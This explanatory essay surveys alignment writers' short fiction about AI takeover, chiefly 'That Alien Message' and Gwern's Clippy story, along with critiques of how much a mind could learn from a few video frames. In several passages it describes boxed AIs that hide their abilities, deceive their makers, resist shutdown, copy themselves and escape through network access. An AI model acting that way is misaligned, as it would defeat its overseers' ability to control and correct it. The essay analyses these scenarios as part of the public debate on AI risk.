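# Short fiction by alignment writers about AI takeover

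## What are these stories, and where did they come from?

People who write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, have produced a small body of short fiction about AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. In *That Alien Message* (May 2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, humanity stands in for an AI. It decodes a signal in the flickering of the stars, concludes that its universe is a simulation, and outwits the slower, less intelligent aliens who run it. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, a routine machine-learning experiment escapes from a technology company and destroys human civilisation in about a month. Readers usually call this one the Clippy story.

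### The ideas behind the stories

Asterisk, a magazine that surveyed the field of AI safety in 2023, traces the worry about AI takeover to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. In 1965 his colleague I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers preferred the word "singularity", which the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized.

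Alignment writers now use the term superintelligence for a mind much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks. Good's argument does not establish how fast the rise would be, because each round of redesign might take an afternoon or ten years, and researchers disagree about the speed. According to Asterisk, Yudkowsky and those who agree with him expect an AI that crosses some threshold to far surpass humans almost at once, while researchers such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra expect AI systems to improve gradually, though perhaps quickly.

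The second camp also worries about takeover. It thinks AIs that outnumber people, think faster and run much of the economy could take power without becoming smarter than their makers. These AIs might use weapons or plagues, side with one country against its rivals, buy up nearly all land and capital, or manipulate people on a large scale. A hard takeoff is therefore one of several routes to takeover, and it makes the most compact story.

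One early proposed precaution was to box an AI, which means keeping it on isolated hardware with few channels to the outside world. But a boxed AI is useful only if somebody reads its output, and that reader is a channel. Yudkowsky pressed this objection before 2008 by staging typed conversations in which he played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him.

The other technical idea a newcomer needs is reward. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a program tries actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers can only score what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Cotra's example, which Asterisk repeats, is an AI trained by the Catholic Church around the year 1500. If it correctly reports that the Earth goes round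 the Sun, its trainers mark it down, so it learns to tell them what they already believe. Chatbot developers who train on human ratings face a milder form of this problem.

A question-and-answer thread from March 2022 contains a compact version of the standard explanation for why an AI with an ordinary job would seize power. The thread closed a long debate called the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.) Suppose that a company trains a very capable AI to make as much steel as possible. The AI models human wishes as accurately as it models metallurgy, so it can predict that people do not want as much steel as it is going to make, but nothing in its training gives those wishes any weight in its choices. It can also predict that people will switch it off once they understand its plan. It can make no steel while switched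 off, so it favours plans in which nobody can switch it off. The steel target alone is therefore enough to lead it to hide copies of itself, give people false reassurances and, in the worst case, kill everyone. The same reasoning applies to an AI trained to maximise paperclips or quarterly profit. Very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

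The person whose question had started the exchange doubted this, arguing that an AI running a steel plant for profit would choose the cheapest and least risky means to its end, and that a war on humanity would be expensive, dangerous and leave nobody to buy the steel. Others replied that a system much cleverer than people could kill them at little cost, and that people left at liberty might build a rival AI. A more basic objection was that developers do not know how to install a chosen goal such as "run this plant at a profit", so the system would end up with whatever goal happened to do well in training, and that goal might not require customers.

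Much of this disagreement is about how hard it would be for an AI to take over. Instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to seek power, but whether open conflict is its best course depends on how easily it would win. An argument can leave that question open, but a story in which the machine wins has to show how, and much of the Clippy story is spent doing so.

### What sets this fiction apart

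Members of LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009, file such pieces under the label *AI Risk Concrete Stories*. The forum's definition covers narratives of possible catastrophes involving advanced AI, often written to make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". This is too loose to define a kind of fiction. Members have applied the label to short stories, but also to a multi-part survey of catastrophic risks and a newspaper report on the British prime minister's plans for policing AI.

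*Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, a collection by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, separates mainstream entertainment from works whose authors set out to understand how AI might develop. Another category holds drafts from the group's own Vignettes Project, whose writers ask for criticism, "especially of departures from realism", and revise in response. The group also rates each work for people who want to think about AI's future, based on its realism, how easy it is to read, and how well it evokes some useful intuition.

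The stories in this report belong to the second and third of those groups. Their writers work on alignment or write about it regularly, and mean to inform as well as entertain. They publish the stories alongside their essays on blogs and forums, where the same readers comment on both. Commercial science fiction writers have to satisfy readers who came for a story, so they may give a machine whatever motives and weaknesses the plot needs. Scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027*, which a team of forecasters released in April 2025, give dates for events so that readers can score them as predictions, whereas Gwern sets his story in an unspecified year, "A.D. 20XX".

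The form of these stories shows that they are meant to teach. Yudkowsky interrupts his story a little past the halfway point, writes "My moral?", and argues in his own voice for a page before returning to the plot. Gwern offers an annotated version with references to the machine-learning literature, and ends with a reading list of technical papers and short stories. A few works are harder to classify. *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella about an AI built for a *My Little Pony* game, appeared on a fan-fiction site, but alignment researchers cite it as an example of a certain kind of bad outcome.

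### Two blog posts, fourteen years apart

"That Alien Message" came out on 22 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky was posting almost every day, and that spring he was in the middle of a long series on quantum physics and its lessons for reasoning. Ten days earlier he had posted a story in that series, "The Failures of Eld Science", about a student named Brennan. In a parenthesis near the start of "That Alien Message", he warns readers that this is not Brennan's world.

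The neighbouring posts explain why a story about aliens appeared on the blog. On 21 May, in "Einstein's Speed", Yudkowsky argued that Einstein reached general relativity on remarkably little evidence because he used what he had unusually well. On 23 May, in "My Childhood Role Model", he argued that the distance between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes all possible minds. The story connects the two claims. According to a summary that LessWrong members later reposted as *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, its point is that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient in an absolute sense. People who followed the blog in order read the story as a step in an argument about evidence, and only its last paragraphs make clear that it is also about boxed AI. Most people now read it apart from the series. In September 2024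 it became an animated film, with a script that Arthur Frost adapted heavily from the original and Yudkowsky reviewed.

By the time Gwern wrote, the technology had changed. In 2008 no system looked like an early version of a general AI, and Yudkowsky didn't describe how one would work. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict text and could also do many tasks nobody had trained it for. Much of its advantage over earlier models came from its size. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern set out the radical reading of such results, which is that intelligence consists of simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Larger models followed, and people could now ask how a specific kind of AI might become dangerous.

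The idea of a hard takeoff also acquired sceptics. Progress through scale looked smooth on the graphs, which fit the views of those who expected a gradual takeoff, and they could fairly ask which known method would produce a sudden one. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over this at length in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, almost 200,000 words of chat logs that MIRI deliberately published in raw form. In the closing thread, from March 2022, participants kept returning to concreteness. One complained that people who describe hopeful futures in general terms may be combining features that cannot occur together, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both odd and even. The remedy, this participant said, was to give at least one fully specified case. The demand was aimed at optimists, but it also applied to pessimists who believed in hard takeoff.

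Gwern's story began as a reply in a discussion thread, according to the note above the forum version, and he gave it its own LessWrong post on 9 March 2022. He later moved all but the opening lines to his website. In his preface, he says he wants to help readers imagine a hard takeoff that relies only on kinds of neural network and scaling effects already known in 2022, and to make the state of the field look strange again. The story is an existence proof, a single example meant to show that such a takeoff is possible, and it leaves open how likely one is. Because he limits himself to known technology, specialists can check the mechanisms he describes.

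The name Clippy refers to both the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office and the paperclip maximiser. The Office paperclip used to interrupt people with offers of help, and its stock phrase gives the story its title. The paperclip maximiser is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the world into paperclips because nobody gave it a reason to stop. One of the first readers of "That Alien Message" joked about the same pair in May 2008, long before Gwern used the name.

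### Literary ancestors

Gwern's reading list has a section on fiction about takeoff, which documents some of the influences on his Clippy story. It includes "That Alien Message" and Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991), in which a drug makes a brain-damaged man more and more intelligent. Chiang tells it in the first person, so he has to show from the inside a mind that neither he nor the reader can match. In R. A. Lafferty's "Slow Tuesday Night" (1965), also on the list, people make and lose several fortunes in a single night. Gwern's story compresses time in a similar way, with headings that run from "1 Second" to "1 Century". His system also asks itself "the last question", a phrase taken from Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), which is about a computer that outlasts the stars.

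The links between "That Alien Message" and earlier work rest more on resemblance. An early reader compared it to Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), in which scientists also study a signal from the sky, and noted that it ends the opposite way. Lem's scientists never learn what their message means, while those in Yudkowsky's story work theirs out.

Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" is closer in plot to Yudkowsky's story. A rich man breeds simulated creatures on a very fast computer, hoping to produce useful minds, and they outgrow his control. Egan tells the story from the programmer's side, while Yudkowsky tells his from inside the simulation. Both date from 2008, so Egan's story is more a contemporary than a source. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) opens with researchers who wake a hostile superintelligence in an old archive. It hides its growth from them, and as it speeds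 up, more happens in each hour than in all the time before. Both of the main takeover stories depend on the same combination of concealment and speed.

### The stories in order of date

The list gives the principal works. Some are closer to essays with a narrative inside them than to short stories.

- 22 May 2008: "That Alien Message", Eliezer Yudkowsky
- January 2009: "Failed Utopia #4-2", Eliezer Yudkowsky
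- 2012: *Friendship Is Optimal*, by an author who signs as Iceman
- 31 March 2021: "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", Andrew Critch
- 9 March 2022: "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", Gwern Branwen
- 26 May 2022: "A Story of AI Risk: InstructGPT-N", Peter Barnett
- 14 February 2024: "Scale Was All We Needed, At First", by an author who signs as GMM
- 7 February 2025: "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years", Joshua Clymer

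## What does "That Alien Message" depict, and what does it argue?

*That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale, and where one person in a thousand, instead of one in a million, is a potential Einstein. One night some stars begin to change brightness, one every 1,005 milliseconds, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The timing is regular only as seen from Earth. Most people assume this is a binary message, but more careful thinkers object that anyone able to dim stars across a galaxy could have sent a DVD.

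Within hours, analysts find that the bits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of 8, and that the sequence nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups. This suggests a picture that arrives row by row, with 512 cells to a row and four colours to a cell. But neighbouring cells in a row resemble each other more than neighbouring cells in a column, which would not be expected in an ordinary flat picture. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when Earth has received 256 rows, or 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

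After years of analysis, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two (the scientists call this 3+2). The other is that the grid encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. Because a theory can fit old data perfectly and still be worthless, someone occasionally shows the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the sequence and checks how well their models predict the other 224. The students keep reinventing both theories and find nothing better.

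Ten years later the stars start again, and 128 bits of the Second Grid are enough to decide between the theories. The new picture looks like the same five-dimensional objects, moved slightly, which none of the leading automaton theories predicted. With two snapshots, physicists can estimate how fast things move. The Third Grid, after another ten years, shows how those speeds change, and physicists have to make major revisions to their equations. The Fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

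Here Yudkowsky breaks off to argue in his own voice. When the story resumes, millennia have passed, and the grids show tentacled creatures moving objects about and making signs. They are trying to teach humanity to say "rock". The humans infer that the senders are not very bright, that their Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates, and that our universe is a simulation running on one of their computers. The humans plan to talk their way out, and to pretend to be stupid until then so that the senders do not notice their own mistake.

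A million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. By then most people are in cryonic suspension, and a crew of nine cloned geniuses runs the Earth. The crew and its successors study alien psychology, persuade the aliens to give them access to the alien internet, break into computers there, and trick an alien into helping them build machines that can act in the outer world. The aliens never suspect anything, and Yudkowsky does not say what becomes of them.

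### The inversion

Humanity represents a boxed AI, and the aliens represent its programmers. The grids represent frames the AI might receive from a webcam, the simulated universe represents the hardware it runs on, and humanity's means of replying represents its output channel.

Yudkowsky never states this outright. In the first half he writes as an outsider, about "this world" and the people in it. After the essay he switches to "we" and "our", so the reader joins the captives at about the moment they discover their captivity. Anyone who knows the debate about boxed AI will recognise the phrase "let us out of the box". The plainest clue is in the last paragraph, where the aliens' "primitive equivalents of rationalists" make much the same objection that Yudkowsky complains about hearing midway through, that there is a theoretical limit to what one can deduce from a finite amount of sensory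 data. This puts Yudkowsky's own readers among the aliens.

Many readers saw this late or not at all. One commenter under *That Alien Message* spent half the story wondering what the lesson was and found the ending a complete surprise. Another had given up three-quarters of the way through and finished only after reading that comment. A newcomer asked whether the people of Earth were collectively the AI. Someone replied that this was close, but that the humans were only a fraction as smart and quick as even an early AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. Another reader wanted the moral moved to the end, since people who reach it halfway through may think the story is over. The summary that members reposted in 2012 as *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* covers the decoding, which it compares to discovering "principles on the order of Galilean gravity" from a frame or two, but leaves out the escape.

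Because the story casts humans as the AI, it also makes the AI a person. One commenter asked how desirable it would have been to make half a billion years of sentient minds think and act exactly as their dim creators wished. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI, his term for one that is safe and benevolent, should not be a person. Its makers could not then harm it by misjudging what makes a life worth living, and they could build in an off switch with a clear conscience. He therefore meant the analogy to show how a captive mind would behave, and did not want a real boxed AI to have the captives' moral standing.

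### The clock

Yudkowsky gives some durations in human time and others in alien time. He says the whole affair takes three alien days and half a billion human years (about 183 billion days), so the humans live about 6 × 10¹⁰ times faster than the aliens. This is a serial speed-up, meaning that each mind thinks faster, rather than many copies thinking at once. The table applies the same ratio to the other events. Figures marked ≈ are calculated rather than taken from the story.

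| Event | Human time | Alien time |
|---|---|---|
| One bit arrives | 1.005 seconds | ≈ 17 trillionths of a second |
| One grid arrives | about a month and a half | ≈ 70 millionths of a second |
| Wait for the next grid | 10 years | ≈ 5 milliseconds |
| Seven grids | 70 years | ≈ 36 milliseconds |
| The aliens explain how to reply | 1 million years | ≈ 9 minutes |
| Humans study the aliens and obtain internet access | ≈ 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
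| Humans learn the network's protocols | ≈ 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
| Humans work out the aliens' biochemistry | about a century | ≈ a twentieth of a second |
| The whole affair | half a billion years | 3 days |

The story's timescales are mostly consistent. One grid every 5 milliseconds is about 200 frames a second, a plausible rate for a fast camera. The "millennia" that pass before the humans understand the lesson about rocks are a second or two for the aliens, roughly the length of a gesture. By the Seventh Grid, when humanity has worked out most of the physics, the camera has been running for less time than a human blink.

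Yudkowsky puts one number in the wrong place. He writes that a hundred million people are born into the crew of nine before it can begin to carry out its plans, but he probably calculated that number for the whole story. Over the full half billion years, each person would serve for 45 years, an ordinary career. If the crew begins to carry out its plans within the first half-hour or so of alien time, each would serve for less than four months.

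The table also shows that outwitting the aliens takes little of the total time. The aliens hand over internet access and lose control of their network within about 45 minutes. The other 71 hours, about 99 per cent of the half billion years, presumably pass while the captives wait for alien laboratories and mail deliveries that they cannot speed up.

A commenter called the difference in speed "completely unrealistic", and Yudkowsky offers no argument for a figure this large. Most of the escape doesn't depend on a ratio that high. If it were a million times smaller, about 60,000, the captives would still have four years to think during the 35 minutes of persuasion and network study, and 500 years over the three days. But the decade they have to study each grid before the next one arrives would shrink to about five minutes.

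### Three claims

"That Alien Message" uses both a story and an argument to support Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence can extract far more from data than humans do. In the story, a civilisation spends ten years on each frame. The essay in the middle goes much further. Yudkowsky asserts that a Bayesian superintelligence, one that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple. He connects the two by pointing out that our own civilisation would think of it too, given a decade per frame.

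Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what a mind can learn from data. On average, one more bit can rule out no more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit reveals nothing about anything it is not correlated with. He argues that these limits are far above anything his fictional scientists achieve. He measures the upper limit by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on data, but which no computer can carry out. A high limit does not show how close a mind that could be built would get to it, and Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its senses efficiently.

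Yudkowsky dramatises the claim that speed alone is decisive but doesn't argue for it. The plot doesn't isolate speed, because the humans are both cleverer and faster than the aliens, and Yudkowsky credits both advantages in his closing sentence. The speed advantage is much larger, though. The humans are 60 billion times faster, while their lead in intelligence is roughly the gap between an undergraduate and an Einstein. The number of humans matters little, since only a handful of them work on the escape at a time.

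Thinking faster gives the captive humans more time to analyze each frame, but it doesn't give them more information about the aliens. One reader complained that the humans learn the laws of the alien universe from three frames, then watch another hundred thousand and learn little more than the word "rock". This follows from Yudkowsky's point about repetitive messages. Once the humans know the physics, they can predict most of each new frame, and they get new information about the aliens only as fast as the aliens do something new.

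The claim that a captive mind would hide its ability rests on a few sentences of plot. The humans think that great power combined with great stupidity is dangerous, and they worry about shutting themselves down by accident. Yudkowsky gives them little other motive, and some readers found this insufficient. One thought that most people would sooner worship the beings who ran their simulation than kill them. Another expected humans to cooperate. Someone else replied that the captives could not count on the aliens to move the computer out of the way of an asteroid, so they would need control over it to survive in the long term. This is instrumental convergence applied to people instead of a machine, and it explains both their secrecy and their wish for control, but not why they never try to bargain.

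### What the story stipulates

Yudkowsky admits in a parenthesis that he makes one convenient assumption, which is that the hardware melts whenever anyone in the story builds a really powerful AI. He says he needs this so that biological humans will still be around after seventy years. It also keeps the captives' intelligence constant, without which the story would be about an intelligence explosion. A real AI might be free to improve itself, so in this respect the captives are weaker than the AI they represent. Their high average IQ makes the decoding believable while keeping their minds recognisably human.

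The captives also already know a great deal, including mathematics, physics and a theory of evolution. One commenter predicted that Einstein, alone in a very fast computer and shown one frame every decade, would go mad and die. Another pointed out that an AI able to read the internet would start with everything humans have written down, which makes up for much of this difference.

The captives also stay united. For half a billion years, nobody warns the aliens, no faction decides to stay, and nobody tampers with the simulation out of curiosity. Yudkowsky makes a civilisation act like a single agent with a single aim by freezing nearly everyone and leaving the work to clones who are known to get along. A lone program might have that unity from the start, but it might also drift from its original aims over so long a period, or disagree with its own copies. Yudkowsky has "computer safeguards"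 supervise the crew, but does not describe how they work.

The plot depends on the aliens being gullible. After the film came out in 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called titotal described *That Alien Message* as a fun story but "a really bad analogy for AI risk". The captives have a whole universe to compute with and real physics to experiment on, while an AI has only the hardware people give it. The aliens also seem never to have dealt with such a mind before. A real AI would have many weaker predecessors and independent rivals, and some of them would probably misbehave first. Its makers might therefore start by warning it that they were watching its every move.

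The objection about hardware is serious, because somebody has to supply the machines for half a billion years of thought. An earlier commenter had estimated the captives at 10²³ times one human mind and concluded that people should not build such a thing. That estimate assumed a speed-up of a hundred trillion, over a thousand times the story's figure. Someone else replied that the danger of an absurdly powerful AI does not make a less powerful one safe. This is true, but neither the reply nor the story shows how much less powerful an AI would have to be to be safe.

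titotal is right that developers have had a long series of weaker systems to learn from, but how much this helps depends on what they do with the lessons. Vigilance alone would not have saved the aliens, since anyone who took an hour to become suspicious would have been too late. A rule made in advance, such as never connecting a new system to the network, doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly, and the captives succeed because the aliens have no such rule or let themselves be talked out of it. In the discussion under *That Alien Message*, another participant agreed that the analogy was poor, but thought the story a fair way to see why very superhuman AIs with the wrong goals would threaten humanity's existence if nobody took other serious countermeasures, which are most of what Yudkowsky left out.

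### Two retellings

"Starwink" (August 2019), by the pseudonymous writer Alicorn, is a commissioned rewrite that expands Yudkowsky's outline into a novelette of about 8,800 words, several times the length of the original. It is still told from the humans' side. The original supports Alicorn's treatment of the dimensions, which one reader called a misunderstanding on the grounds that the senders only transmit flat pictures of a three-dimensional world. Yudkowsky writes of objects in a five-dimensional space and of a 3+2 universe, and the film's aliens are also five-dimensional.

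The film, from the YouTube channel Rational Animations, changes more. Arthur Frost's script drops the essay in the middle. Instead, children who grew up with the grids ask how anyone could learn so much from four pictures, and their elders explain that the mathematics already existed, that each bit can at most halve one's uncertainty, and that four grids contain about sixteen million bits. Frost cuts the falling apple and Solomonoff induction, so the film defends only what its characters do. He also cuts the melting hardware, so the film gives no reason why a planet of geniuses never builds an AI. The narrator never mentions AI, so viewers have to recognise the parallel themselves.

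The timescale also differs. The captives work for a million years before the final stage, instead of half a billion, and the narrator says that everything they have seen by then amounts to 167 minutes of video. This implies ten frames a second and a speed-up of about 3 × 10⁹, a twentieth of the original figure. At that rate, three more alien days would last some 26 million years for the humans, but the narrator describes them as "lifetimes".

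Frost also gives the captives a clearer motive. The aliens could deliberately switch off the simulation at any time, so nobody is safe until humanity gets out. One viewer who later read the original thought its Earth was "a slight bit on the mean side" by comparison.

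## Could a mind learn so much from so little data?

In the most disputed passage of *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the time it had seen "the third frame of a falling apple". He allows that the machine might rate Newton's mechanics as more likely, but says it would still have relativity "under direct consideration". He adds that the machine "might guess it from the first frame" if it saw a bent blade of grass.

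General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time and falling objects follow the curvature. In Newton's older theory, masses attract each other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance. Yudkowsky thinks a machine could get to Einstein's theory so soon because it could work out the mathematics before it had the data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. Yudkowsky also thinks the physics of our universe is not very complicated in an absolute sense.

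### How much one bit can rule out

One bit removes, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and those that predict a 1 hold a share p of the total probability. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates a share 1 − p, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates a share p. The expected loss is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, when p is one half. A surprising bit can eliminate more. If p is 0.9, a 0 eliminates 90 per cent of the probability, but it arrives only one time in ten, and the expected loss over both outcomes is 18 per cent.

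Each ideal bit halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so 20 bits are enough to identify one hypothesis out of about a million, and 300 are enough for one out of more hypotheses than the observable universe has atoms.

Solomonoff induction applies this reasoning to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and predicts from the weights of the remaining programs. The toy example below uses five programs with invented lengths and the data 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

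| Program | Length | Starting weight | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 1 1 1 1 | Fails at bit 1 |
| All zeros | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | Fails at bit 2 |
| Alternate, starting with 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 1 0 1 0 | Fails at bit 3 |
| One zero, then ones | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 1 1 1 1 | Fails at bit 4 |
| Repeat 0 1 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 1 1 0 1 | Survives |

The first bit removes a quarter of the probability, the second removes a third of what is left, and the third and fourth each remove half of what remains. The fifth removes nothing, because the only surviving program had already predicted it. The full method also keeps infinitely many longer programs that fit the data so far, such as one that repeats 0 1 1 for five bits and then prints only zeros. These programs get little weight because they are long, but no finite amount of data rules them all out. No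 computer can carry out the full method, because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print its next bit.

Under this scheme, a theory L bits long needs roughly L bits of evidence in its favour to make up for its low starting weight. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits. If a theory of physics takes up a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, a single frame contains over 900 times as many bits. Yudkowsky's sentence looks almost cautious by this count, which assumes that the bits in the frame are evidence about gravity.

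### What a falling apple shows

In 2023 titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics and later called the story a bad analogy for AI risk, published a rebuttal. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that three frames of an apple, with no other information, would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely.

titotal grants that the machine can decode the image file and that the first few pictures would teach it a great deal. Suppose the apple turns slightly between two frames. Points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge, while some markings disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this a clever observer could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that the object's speed can change. But three positions give only two speeds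 and one acceleration, so it takes at least a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant. After a few more frames the machine can predict the rest, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A 400-megapixel camera, as titotal points out, is no better than a Game Boy's if the room is dark and the lens cap is on.

The apple's fall might even count against Newton's theory that all masses attract one another. Two apples falling side by side accelerate downwards at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other. To an observer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence that apples do not attract each other.

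titotal works out how weak the attraction is for two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹² for both the force and the acceleration, apparently because the division was left out, so the published acceleration is more than ten times too small. Alone in a vacuum, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days titotal gives. In ten seconds each would move a little over a nanometre, while titotal says a tenth of a nanometre.

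Even with the correction, the apples' movement is too small for the webcam to detect. Three frames at 30 a second span a fifteenth of a second, during which each apple would move about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres towards the other. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is less than a ten-billionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze, which titotal estimates at 0.02 newtons, pushes an apple about seven billion times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls it. Averaging over many videos might not remove the problem, since one apple can disturb the air around its neighbour in a way that looks like a pull.

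Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. He needed a lead ball of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal uses the case to argue that physicists learn laws by isolating one variable at a time, and that nobody runs such an experiment by accident.

A webcam can record a downward acceleration, but the acceleration has many possible explanations. The camera may be inside an accelerating spaceship. The ground may push or pull on everything with a constant force, or attract some hidden property that resembles electric charge. Objects may simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. The camera also can't show that gravity weakens with distance,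 because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height.

The spaceship is an awkward example for both sides. Einstein began from the idea that a person in a closed lift cannot distinguish gravity from steady acceleration, so the same observation that fails to single out Newton's theory is also a starting point for Einstein's. But Einstein also knew that objects of every weight and material fall alike, which one apple cannot show. Astronomers had far better data for testing his theory, too. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree.

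According to titotal, the grass is no more helpful. A blade's shape depends on its weight, density and cell structure, and a machine that knows none of these cannot separate their effects from that of gravity.

titotal had also played a trick. The essay opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and asks readers to think about how a superintelligence might get general relativity out of them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine in a simulation would have to take such possibilities seriously, since any law that someone could program might be the law of its world.

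The trick shows that those two pictures do not determine the law of gravity. It shows less about real photographs, which record real light. Some readers suggested that a machine could use the colours to work out how hot objects glow, and from there reach quantum theory. titotal answered that a webcam reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers per pixel, which is too few to reconstruct it, and another reader doubted that an ordinary camera could pick up the relevant detail above its own noise. Others argued that because apples need organic chemistry, a machine that worked out which simple laws permit living things might arrive at ours without seeing anything fall. Computer graphics weaken this argument too, although one reader replied that whoever made the graphics must also live in a universe.

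### What "under consideration" leaves to the camera

Yudkowsky's wording doesn't claim that a superintelligence would deduce general relativity. A person testing explanations may hold three or four in mind, while a superintelligence might hold millions, including general relativity at a very low probability. titotal mentions this reading but sets it aside because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations. The weaker claim is easy to defend, but the footage of the apple adds almost nothing to it, since a machine that knew Riemann's geometry could have written down Einstein's equations before the camera was switched on.

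One of titotal's critics made a better argument, which is that the video can't favour Newton over Einstein either. Relativistic corrections to the motion of an apple falling at half a metre a second are about three parts in 10¹⁸. Both theories therefore give every frame practically the same probability, so the video doesn't change how probable one theory is relative to the other. Which one ranks higher depends on how simple each is.

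The critic suspected that Newton's theory looks much simpler to people mainly because they find flat space obvious. Einstein's equation is a short formula to a mind as comfortable with curved geometry as with flat. titotal replied that Newton's law still takes fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would skip both theories and use a constant acceleration. The critic objected that this confuses being easy to simulate with being simple to state.

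Each is partly right about Solomonoff induction. The method doesn't penalize programs for running slowly. But its hypotheses are programs, and the code that solves the equations adds to their length. A program that assumes a constant acceleration, with no theory behind it, is shorter than either rival and fits the apple's motion just as well.

titotal eventually agreed that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. The critic, for his part, declined to defend the three-frame claim and allowed that it might be an overstatement.

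### Bridge rules and the cost of searching

Another reader estimated that general relativity or quantum theory would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, and that a couple of megabytes of pictures would be more than an ideal reasoner needed. This leaves out most of the hypothesis, because predicting pixels from a law of gravity also requires specifying where the camera is, what is in front of it, how its lens and sensor turn light into numbers, and the order in which the numbers arrive. The rules that link a world's laws to the data an observer in it receives are called bridge rules.

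Bridge rules and local facts may take far more bits to specify than the laws, since they have to describe a planet with apples on it and a camera pointing at one. Solomonoff induction penalises every bit equally, so it may assign a higher probability to a world with more complicated laws and a simpler connection to the data. Such a world might contain no apple, only a grid of coloured cells in which a red patch moves downwards.

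The reader who had proposed the kilobyte accepted the point but guessed that a megabyte of bridge rules would be enough, and that a gigabyte of video showing an apple fall in a forest might be enough to find the laws of physics. Nobody in the discussion calculated either figure. A gigabyte is about 1,100 uncompressed frames, or 36 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. If the gigabyte guess were right, Yudkowsky's figure of three frames would be too low by a factor of several hundred, but he would still be right that a superior mind could learn physics from remarkably little data.

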